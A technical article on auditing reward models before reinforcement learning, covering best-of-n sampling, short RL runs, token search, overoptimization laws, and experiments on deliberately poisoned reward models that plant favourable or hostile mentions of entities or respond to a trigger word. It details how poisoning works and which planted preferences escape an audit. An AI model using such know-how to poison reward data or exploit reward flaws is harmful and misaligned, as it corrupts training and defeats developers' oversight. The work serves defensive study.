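# Auditing a reward model by optimizing against it before training

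## What the audit is and what it needs

Developers usually finish a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the responses are scored, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A program can provide the score when it can check the answer, as with code or arithmetic. For advice, essays and conversation, which a program can't check this way, the score often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number predicting how much people would like the response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still relies on such models for open-ended tasks, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one for conversational quality that the company recalibrates against new human ratings.

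The audit checks the reward model before the language model trains on it. An auditor searches for the responses that the reward model scores highest, reads them, and looks for a phrase, a name or a habit that recurs without making the responses any better. Someone may have planted the reward model's preference for it, or the preference may be accidental. Reinforcement learning also favors high-scoring responses, so the language model could well pick up the same feature.

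### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt x and mark the one they prefer, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The standard treatment of such pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the chance that a person picks y⁺ depend on the gap between the two scores. Training then adjusts the reward model r to minimize, on average over the pairs,

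loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and an auditor has to work with differences between responses to the same prompt.

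Researchers call the language model that produces the responses the policy. It trains to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term penalizes drift. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the one it started with, in nats (a unit of information like the bit, but with natural logarithms). The developer sets β, and a smaller value lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise the score.

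Developers want the penalty because the score is only a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized too far against such a score. Human labels cost too much, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized responses against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Overoptimization is this second stage, where the reward model's score still rises but real quality no longer rises with it.

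### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers normally test a reward model on pairs of responses kept out of its training, counting how often it scores the preferred response higher. A model can do well on this test and still give extra points for content nobody asked for.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, however much of it there is. If the better answer in most pairs is also the longer one, then "longer is better" fits the labels about as well as the true reward does, and held-out pairs from the same source will not distinguish the two.

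The test also averages over ordinary responses, while optimization selects the highest-scoring ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that when a developer draws 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time. A fault confined to that 1% barely changes the average. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two occur 49% of the time each and have true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6; the third occurs 2% of the time and has acceptability of 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the rare output happens to have. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks sound on nearly everything the model writes, but it gives the highest score to the worst output.

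*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two judge models that had similar results on the standard reward-model benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that when a developer edits a reward model to remove one bias, no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether the edit removed the bias, moved it to another feature or made things worse, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. They recommend checking the edit under best-of-n sampling or policy training, with at least two reference policies. This is about as strong a theoretical case for optimizing against a reward model before training as the literature offers, but it concerns biases that have already been identified, and an auditor is often looking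 for unknown ones.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) defines preference poisoning as the injection of new preference pairs into the data so that the trained language model behaves as an attacker wishes. In the paper's version, the attacker wants favourable or hostile mentions of some entity, such as Coca-Cola, and adds pairs in which the "preferred" reply contains one. Poisoned pairs amounting to 1–5% of the dataset were enough to produce this behaviour, and accuracy on clean pairs did not change. The attack needs preference labels to corrupt, so it cannot affect rewards that come from fixed rules, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) observes.

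Some attackers plant a preference that becomes active only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a string or feature, usually in the prompt. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a public reward model that its makers had deliberately poisoned with the trigger word "SUDO". On 1,580 pairs that the model had ranked correctly, inserting the word into the prompt reversed the ranking 92.5% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues use no trigger, so any prompt might reveal the planted preference, which makes their attack easier for an audit to catch.

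### The steps

1. The auditor chooses prompts and a starting policy. The natural choice of policy is the one that the developer is about to train, because its habits decide what training has to work with. The prompts should cover many topics, since a reward model can favour something on one kind of request only, and a trigger that appears in none of them will stay hidden.
2. The auditor optimizes responses against the candidate reward model, by one of the methods below.
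3. The auditor collects the top scorers across all the prompts.
4. Two comparisons follow. Unoptimized responses from the same policy give the base rate, meaning how often the content turns up anyway. A reference scorer (a second reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a person) gives a second opinion on whether the top scorers are any good.
5. The auditor looks for content that recurs in the top scorers and is scarcer in the unoptimized responses.
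6. Each suspicion then gets its own test.

The audit needs base rates. In the starting policies used in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 39% of responses already ended with a summary, so finding summaries in 40% of the top-scoring responses would not have shown that summaries raise the reward.

The usual tool for the last step is a pair of responses that differ only in the suspected content. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models rewrite responses to add or remove one attribute with as few changes as possible, then averaged the difference in score. That average measures how much the attribute raises the reward model's score. They used rewriting models from three companies, because a single rewriter may introduce the same side effect every time, and they counted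 an attribute as a bias only if the reward model favoured it and a language-model judge did not. On Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, 17 candidates survived all their filters. On fresh prompts, 10 of the 17 held up with both the reward model and the judge, so an auditor who skipped this final test would have reported seven unconfirmed biases.

The paired test can also miss an effect that optimization reveals. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined a reward model that favoured responses containing the word "AI". In pairs with similar content, the version with the word won 76.9% of the time. Four outside reward models gave the "AI" versions in these pairs lower scores on average. But under best-of-n sampling, all four gave higher average scores to the responses with the bias. The most likely explanation is that in naturally sampled responses, the word appeared alongside other qualities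 that those models reward.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the same gap by comparing two forecasts of how a policy would change after an edit to its reward model. The forecast based on the score lost when a feature is deleted explained 50% of the change after 200 training steps, while the one based on how the feature and the change in score vary together across sampled responses explained 82%. An auditor therefore needs both the paired test, which shows what the reward model rewards, and the top scorers, which are a better guide to what training will produce.

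### Three ways to optimize, and the access each needs

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. The auditor draws n responses to a prompt from the starting policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires only samples from the policy and scores from the reward model, so an outsider without access to either model's weights can do it. The auditor doesn't train anything, and every output is something the starting policy could have written, so the top-scoring responses stay readable. For the same reason, content the policy almost never writes will almost never appear, however large a bonus the reward model gives it.

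A short RL run gets past that limit at least partly, because each update makes the rewarded content more common, so the next update has more of it to reward. The auditor trains a copy of the policy for a limited number of steps, sees which way its responses shift, and discards it. For this, the auditor needs the policy's weights, a working training setup and the hardware to run it, but still needs only scores from the reward model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that a full run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, and that teams test most edits to a reward model on short runs or not at all.

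Whether a policy learns to exploit a flaw in a reward model during a short run depends partly on luck, so one run without exploitation is weak evidence that the reward model has no such flaws. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on a puzzle and found that when the right action was rare, a run learned it everywhere or not at all. They could predict which from the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win, calculated before training. The odds were even at about 35 groups. Their models had at most 85 million parameters, but larger systems show a similar pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injected known biases into a reward in eight settings. In two of them the policy never exploited the bias, which the paper tentatively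 attributes to rarity. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that repeated runs of the same recipe began to exploit loopholes in coding rewards at quite different times.

The early direction can also mislead. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a forecast made before training ranked a set of edits almost perfectly by how much exploitation they caused over the first 30 steps. By step 200 the order had reversed, although it held for ordinary upgrades of the reward model.

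Token search relies less on a policy, or doesn't use one at all. The auditor searches directly for the highest-scoring sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models read, even if a policy would never write them. The efficient versions need the reward model's weights because they use gradients (the rate at which the score changes as the input changes) to pick promising substitutions, then score those candidates to see which ones help. A search can also work from scores alone, but it needs many more queries. The advantage of token search is that it can find flaws even when their base rate is low. The drawback is that it often finds isolated oddities. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy note that earlier searches of this type found specific adversarial examples that are hard to translate into a description of a general bias.

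An audit can also optimize the policy's instructions instead of its weights, which takes less compute than a short RL run. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had a strong language model repeatedly rewrite a system prompt to raise the reward. The finished prompts often described the exploit in plain English, and reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the policy to converge. However, most of their runs told the rewriting model to look for exploits, and they chose tasks where a simple exploit existed.

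Developers can also forecast the effects of training without optimizing. Reflection AI scored a few dozen groups of responses before training and measured how common each behaviour was and how much higher its rewards were than those of the alternatives. With one constant fitted on an earlier run, these measurements predicted whether training would amplify or suppress an unwanted behaviour, and the company used the predictions to reduce needless markdown and template-heavy answers. For behaviours developers already suspect, this looks like a better choice than a short RL run. But someone has to name the behaviour first and the samples have to contain it, and a planted preference may meet neither condition.

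### What the audit may turn up

Most of what the audit finds will be ordinary bias toward length, headers, bullet points and flattery. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to responses with invented quotations from officials and, on some topics, to responses with triple spaces between words. Such biases come from the preference data or the training, without an attacker, and the reference scorer usually exposes them because the responses get worse as the reward model's score rises.

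A second possibility is nonsense that scores well, such as a garbled string that no person would prefer to anything. The reward model has learned nothing useful about such text. Token search finds it most easily, and it matters only if a policy would ever produce it during training.

Planted preferences are harder to recognize, because a competent attacker keeps the responses good. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned replies to resemble the originals. A clean reward model, trained on the Reddit portion of their data, scored those replies above the original preferred ones in 62% of pairs for favourable mentions of the entity and 67% for hostile ones. A reference model like that would not flag the top-scoring responses. The auditor can recognize a planted preference by the size of the bonus for one particular name, but has to go back to the training pairs to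 establish intent, because the outputs cannot prove it.

Published research focuses heavily on the first two kinds of finding. The literature review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues cites about a dozen works on biases and their repair, and two on poisoning. Results on bias are only indirect evidence about planted preferences, mainly because the base rates differ. Every response has a length, and a typical response from Wang, Zhang and colleagues' starting policies contained about sixteen headers and bold phrases, so even weak optimization has plenty to select from. They also planted preferences themselves, for measurement, and the rarest feature they used, a list of outside resources, still appeared in 3% of responses. A brand name picked by an attacker could easily be far rarer.

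## How far sampling, training and token search reach

Suppose a reward model gives extra points to any response that mentions a certain brand, and the brand's base rate is p. Whether the brand appears among an audit's top-scoring responses depends on p and the size of the bonus, and their effects differ greatly between sampling, training and token search.

### What a batch of samples contains

One response lacks the brand with probability 1 − p. If the auditor draws n responses independently, all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

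chance that at least one response has it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With n = 32, content with a base rate of 5.3% (from one of the poisoning experiments in the next section) appears in the batch for about 82% of prompts, while content with a base rate of 0.1% appears for about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing content with base rate p on a given prompt, the auditor needs roughly 3/p samples, or about 3,000 for the rarer content.

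Using many prompts makes rare content easier to detect. With 1,000 prompts and 32 samples each, content with a base rate of 0.1% will appear in the samples for about 31 prompts. If the reward model always scores a response with that content highest, about 31 of the 1,000 top scorers will contain it, compared with about one in 1,000 unoptimized responses. This is close to the largest possible increase. Best-of-n sampling can make content with base rate p at most n times as common, because 1 − (1 − p)^n never exceeds np. If the policy writes the brand once in a million responses, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the audit's 32,000 responses will contain it.

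All this assumes the same base rate on every prompt. When base rates differ, the chance of seeing the content at least once, with one response per prompt, is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the base rates for each prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for the risk that at least one of many queries draws out a bad output. Suppose the brand appears in 10% of responses on one prompt in a hundred and never elsewhere, for an average of 0.1%. A batch of 32 responses to one of those prompts would have a 97% chance of revealing it. But a set of 50 prompts has about a 60% chance of including none of them, and then drawing more samples per prompt would not help.

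Jones and colleagues also measured each query's probability of producing a given behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. They could forecast the risk on a larger set of queries by fitting a line to the ten highest values, after a transformation. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. An auditor could use the method to estimate how common a phrase becomes on the prompts most likely to draw it out, but the auditor must already suspect the phrase. The method also assumes that the audit's prompts come from the same distribution as the ones used in training.

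### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Researchers usually express the strength of best-of-n sampling as a KL divergence from the starting policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from each response's percentile u, the fraction of the policy's responses that score below it. For an ordinary sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density over best-of-n responses gives the formula. Its value is 2.5 nats at n = 32, about 6 at n = 1,000, and about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest batch that Gao and colleagues used.

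Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact if no two responses tie and n²δ is far below 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. The paper's counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. Always giving the better one produces a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. More sampling can't raise the divergence above that, but the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models. The formula should be accurate at n = 32 for essays and advice, where a policy almost never writes the same text twice, but it won't be for one-word answers.

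### A bonus has to beat the best of the rest

The auditor reads only the highest-scoring response in each batch, so a response that mentions the brand must outscore the rest to be seen. Suppose scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution and exactly one response in a batch of 32 mentions the brand. Without a bonus, that response wins one time in 32. With a bonus of one standard deviation it wins about 17% of the time, with two about 48%, and with three about 80%. The bonus has to be this large because the best of the other 31 responses scores, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean.

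The highest score in a batch rises slowly with batch size, and the best of 3,000 responses averages about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. For example, content with a base rate of 0.1% and a bonus of two standard deviations appears in 95% of batches at n = 3,000 but scores highest in only about a fifth of them. At n = 32, it scores highest on about 1.5% of prompts. With little extra work, an auditor can catch some of the cases where the content appears but doesn't score highest by reading the top few responses in each batch.

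### What reinforcement learning converges to

The training objective from the previous section, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the trained one, and define a third policy on each prompt:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the training objective gives

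average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Researchers call this reweighting exponential tilting.

A bonus b therefore multiplies the odds that a response contains the brand by exp(b/β), provided the rest of the score has the same distribution with and without the brand. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the bonus is 5 and β is 0.5, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The odds rise from about 1 in 10,000 to 2.2 to 1, so the brand appears in about 69% of responses. Best-of-n sampling would need about 11,600 samples per prompt to produce the brand that often, even if responses with the brand always outscored those without it.

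Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so once a response wins, it makes no difference whether the bonus was 5 or 50. In the tilted policy, the bonus is divided by β and then exponentiated, so both values strongly affect the response's share. At β = 1, the same bonus gives a share of only 1.5%. An auditor who tries to predict the result of training therefore needs the developer's actual β and reward scaling, though only their ratio matters.

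The table shows how differently rarity affects the two methods. Its last column gives β · log((1 − p)/p), the bonus at which half of all responses at the optimum would contain the content.

| Base rate | Batches of 32 containing it | Samples per prompt for a 95% chance | Bonus for a half share at the optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 82% | 55 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 4.6 |
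| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 3 million | 6.9 |

When content becomes a thousand times rarer, finding it by sampling takes about a thousand times as many samples, but at the optimum a reward bonus only 3.5 points larger offsets the added rarity.

### Why a short run stops early

A short RL run doesn't reach this optimum. To see why, let θ be the log-odds that a response mentions the brand and θ₀ its starting value, and suppose training could adjust θ alone. The slope of the objective would then be

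p(1 − p) · [ b − β(θ − θ₀) ]

where p is now the brand's current share. The bracket falls to zero once the log-odds have risen by b/β, which is the optimum again. The factor in front of it sets the pace. In the example above, the slope starts at 0.0005 and is more than 50 times steeper by the time the share reaches 1%. The share stays close to zero for a long stretch and then climbs quickly, so a short run can easily end on the flat part. Real training adjusts billions of parameters at once and optimizers rescale the gradient, so the timing will differ, but the slow start is a general problem with rare content.

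In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Putting the brand in 69% of responses requires a divergence of at least 5.7 nats. If the same square law held, a run one-tenth as long would have reached about 0.06 nats, enough to put the brand in at most 1.4% of responses. A reader skimming a few dozen outputs would miss that. But 1.4% is 140 times the base rate, so an auditor who counts phrases across several thousand responses and compares them with unoptimized samples could still catch it.

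The slope is also an average over everything the policy might write. A run estimates it from the responses it samples, and if none of them mentions the brand, nothing pushes the policy toward mentioning it. A run of 100 steps with 512 responses each samples 51,200 responses. At the starting rates, it would sample content with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 about five times, and would have a 5% chance of sampling content with a base rate of one in a million. Five may well be too few, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' small models needed 35 or so winning groups for even odds.

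*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics to sample from a tilted policy without any training. The method cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result depending largely on how the score changed. After enough repetitions, the texts come from the model's own distribution multiplied by an exponential of the score, the same form as the optimum above. Reweighting them then recovers how often the original model would write each kind of text.

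One test of this method used an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with a readability formula as the score. With about 400 million tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling detected with the same number. Many of the extreme texts consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times. The model assigned these texts fairly high probability, although no person would write them. An auditor could replace the readability formula with a reward model, since the method needs only completions and scores. However, the 400 million tokens covered only one prompt.

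### How quality rises and then falls

Scaling laws for overoptimization describe the average quality of responses as optimization continues, without reference to any particular feature. Gao and colleagues fitted the first ones in 2022. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: d · (A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (A − B·log d)

A and B are constants fitted separately for each method. A measures how fast quality improves at first, and B measures how strongly it turns down later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/2B. That curve, chosen using batches of up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000. B was smaller for larger reward models. The size of the policy made little difference to the amount of overoptimization, but only two sizes were compared.

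For an audit, the comparison of the two methods matters more than the curves. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same change in quality, partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. An auditor therefore can't convert the 2.5 nats of best-of-32 into an equivalent number of training steps. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal reward-model scores. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping the run earlier, so short runs look like a fair preview of heavily penalized ones.

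These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but the pattern has also appeared in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. These methods have no separate reward model for an auditor to optimize against.

The newest law adds the amount of preference data, which the 2022 work varied without finding a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat alignment as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, with M noisy comparisons as the only guide. They prove that with a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

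√ min( log M, K )

leaving aside a correction for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. Past the point where K reaches about log M, the data can't support any further improvement. In their tests a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and they trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak in true quality closely followed the square root of log M, although for the smallest reward model log M itself fitted about equally well.

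With 100,000 comparisons, log M is 11.5 nats, while best-of-32 uses only 2.5. The constants are uncertain, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that best-of-32 usually stays on the rising part of the curve, where the top-scoring responses really are better than average. An auditor looking for a reward model's general weaknesses will have to optimize harder. Best-of-32 should still reveal a large bonus for a reasonably common phrase, because that bonus can be detected even if the average response doesn't get worse.

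It is less clear how general the decline is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a result that quality inevitably improves and then declines under a broad class of best-of-n-style methods. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that some proxy always beats not optimizing at all if the optimization is constrained enough, but that a sufficiently capable optimizer without constraints does worse than an uninformed one unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. However, quality never declines under some reward errors, so any claim of inevitability depends on assumptions about the errors.

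### Heavy and light tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out which reward model errors do lasting damage. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. Incomes and financial returns are examples, whereas normal distributions have light tails.

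Their first theorem says that if the reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, then some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as small as you like. If an event has probability q, making it happen a larger fraction α of the time costs about

α · log(α/q)

nats, when α is small. To add c points to the average reward, a policy can put probability c/t on responses that score above t. As t grows, the required share shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm grows, because such responses become rarer, but under a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the total cost falls toward zero. If the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, for example, a policy that scores above 10,000 once in a thousand responses gains at least 10 points on average, and pays 0.02 nats. Under a normal distribution the logarithm grows with t², so waiting for more extreme scores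 makes the gain more expensive. Light tails thus put a ceiling on the average reward available at any given KL divergence.

When the error has a heavy tail and true value has a light one, the high reward can come almost entirely from error, with the responses no better on average than before training. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but according to the paper, whether training finds one depends on how training unfolds.

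The reassuring theorem has stricter conditions. If true value V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. The error's tail also matters when one keeps only responses with a reward above a rising threshold, which is closer to best-of-n sampling. When the error is independent of true value, average true value keeps increasing if the error is light-tailed, but falls back to its starting level if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed.

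The assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of the true value V is the weak point. In one example from the paper, V follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, so they have light tails, and they average zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high reward is much more likely to come from a large positive error on a mediocre response than from an excellent response, so the average true value of responses above a reward threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises.

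A planted preference violates independence by design, because its error depends on particular content. Light tails are therefore weak evidence about whether someone has tampered with a reward model. The public reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they also suspect that dependence caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured (a later section covers those tests).

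Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence between true value and error isn't always harmful. If the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than error, increasing the reward keeps increasing true value, whatever their correlation. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to fall on poor responses, and optimization drives true value to its minimum. How the two are related determines the outcome, and an auditor can't know that relationship without looking at the top-scoring responses.

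Heavy tails would also make the audit's methods give different results. Best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely, which limits the influence of extreme scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such limit. A best-of-n audit could therefore find no problem and still miss the responses that training later exploits. So far this looks more like a risk to check for than one developers routinely face. Zhang and colleagues had to raise ordinary reward scores to the sixth, eighth and tenth power or add heavy-tailed noise to get heavy tails for their experiments.

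### Searching without a policy

Token search avoids the base-rate limit because it maximizes r(y) without regard to p. It can find a brand name that the policy writes once in a billion responses as easily as a common word, provided that some series of substitutions leads the search to the name.

A high score from token search doesn't indicate what training would produce, because the search can find strings that no training run would come near. Kwa and colleagues ran a search of this kind with strings of 133 tokens. Under Llama 2-chat, a chat model from Meta, the best string had a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly one chance in 10^582. That is about 10 nats per token, close to the figure for tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. By the formula above, a policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat, and its average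 reward would rise by only about 0.026. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence with about 1.7 million responses per prompt. With β at 0.5, the string would need a reward advantage of about 670 points to make up half the policy's responses at the optimum, but it scored less than 3 points above the average.

But the string's own probability can understate the risk. If one word in it earns most of the points, the effect on training depends on how often the policy writes that word in ordinary responses. An auditor can measure the word's bonus with the paired test and then estimate that frequency.

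When that rate is too low to measure by sampling, a search can sometimes be used to estimate it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often random inputs make a small language model produce one particular token. Their best method searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights each one by its probability under the original input distribution, so that the result estimates how often the token would occur on random inputs. This method beat both plain sampling and an extrapolation from the model's internal activations.

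Estimating a rare event's probability by token search still requires the search to find a suitable input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They point out that for the rarest targets these searches often find no suitable input and return an estimate of exactly zero, even though the true probability was always positive. A token search that finds no planted preference in a reward model may also have missed one.

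## Experiments on deliberately poisoned reward models

Finding out what an audit would miss requires reward models whose planted preferences are already known. Baumgärtner and colleagues built 24 of them in 2024 to test an attack. They never ran an audit, but they trained their policies by repeated best-of-n sampling and published how often the planted content appeared at each stage, so their figures show fairly directly what an auditor would have seen. They used a 3-billion-parameter reward model and an 11-billion-parameter policy, both from Google's FLAN-T5 family and now old.

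### Planting a preference for a name

The researchers tested the attack on six targets: Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. For each target, they tried to make the policy produce favourable mentions and, separately, unfavourable ones. They did this on two public preference datasets, one drawn from Reddit votes and one from conversations with an AI assistant, for a total of 24 cases.

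They added 3,500 pairs to the Reddit data (1% of the total) and 2,000 to the assistant data (4.6%). In at least half of the added pairs, the preferred reply mentioned the entity in the intended tone, and the other was a reply that people had rejected. The rest taught the tone, for instance by ranking a favourable mention above an unfavourable one. In a variant without these tone pairs, the reward model gave high scores to almost any mention of the entity, friendly or hostile.

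Clean and poisoned reward models both ranked about 72% of ordinary pairs correctly. They differed on pairs that matched each planted reply with the reply people had originally preferred. On the assistant data, the clean model scored the planted reply higher in 22% of these pairs, and the poisoned models did so in 88% on average. On the Reddit data, the figures were 65% and 90%.

The researchers then trained the policy for three rounds, each time using best-of-32 sampling on every prompt and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses. They counted an attack as successful if mentions in the wanted tone trended upward and reached at least 10% of test prompts by the end. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, the final policy mentioned the entity on at least 95% of prompts, even when it was irrelevant to the prompt. The six failures were five unfavourable cases,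 which ended at 3% or lower, and the favourable Coca-Cola case on the Reddit data, which ended at about 6%.

The table shows selected results. The middle columns give the percentage of replies that mentioned the entity in any tone, and the last column shows how often the reward model scored the planted reply above the preferred one.

| Case | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
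| Pfizer, favourable, Reddit | 30.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Refugees, favourable, assistant | 3.5 | 21.0 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| Shell, unfavourable, assistant | 3.4 | 9.1 | 71.8 | 86.7 |
| Antifa, unfavourable, assistant | 2.2 | 9.3 | 58.6 | 82.8 |
| Coca-Cola, unfavourable, assistant | 1.4 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 71.4 |
| Coca-Cola, favourable, Reddit | 3.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 94.0 |
| Shell, unfavourable, Reddit | 6.5 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 91.6 |
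| Pfizer, unfavourable, assistant | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 77.1 |

The paper draws two thresholds from these results, but neither fully separates the attacks that succeeded from those that failed. The first is based on how often the starting policy already mentioned the entity in the tone the attacker wanted. Every attack succeeded when this rate was above 5.3%, but so did six of the 12 at or below it. The second threshold is a reward model that scores the planted reply higher in at least 82.8% of pairs. Only one attack succeeded below that level (unfavourable Coca-Cola on the assistant data), but three of the six failures were above it.

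It is also not entirely clear what the 5.3% measures, because the paper describes these percentages as shares of the starting policy's samples in one place and as shares of its top-ranked replies in another. If the second description is right, selection had already raised the figure, and the rate among all samples was lower.

### What an auditor would have seen

An auditor who ran a single round and read the results would have found the entity named in more than half of the replies in nine of the 24 cases, all of them favourable. In another five cases, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the replies would have named it. Anyone reading fifty answers about caffeine, stocks and bread would notice a drug company in every fifth one.

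In the other ten cases, between 1% and 11% of replies named the entity after one round. The poisoning succeeded by round three in four of these. Those four should worry an auditor most, because one round shows little even though the full training plants the content. Counting mentions of the entity would have helped with three of them. For example, mentions of Antifa in the unfavourable assistant case rose from about 52 to 219 across some 2,350 test prompts, which is hard to see by skimming but obvious in a word count. In the fourth, unfavourable Coca-Cola, the count rose only from about 33 to 47 after one round, which could be chance, and reached about 300 after three.

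An auditor comparing top scorers with unoptimized responses would have missed most of the six failed attacks. In four of them the entity was rarer after three rounds than at the start, so the comparison would have shown no change or a slight decrease. One of the four was the Reddit case with hostile mentions of Shell, even though its reward model scored the planted reply higher in 91.6% of pairs. The paper doesn't explain this result. One plausible reason is that the planted replies in the paired test came from PaLM 2, a stronger model told to imitate the preferred reply, while the policy had to write its own criticism of Shell. Clumsy criticism may have lowered the score more than the mention of Shell raised it.

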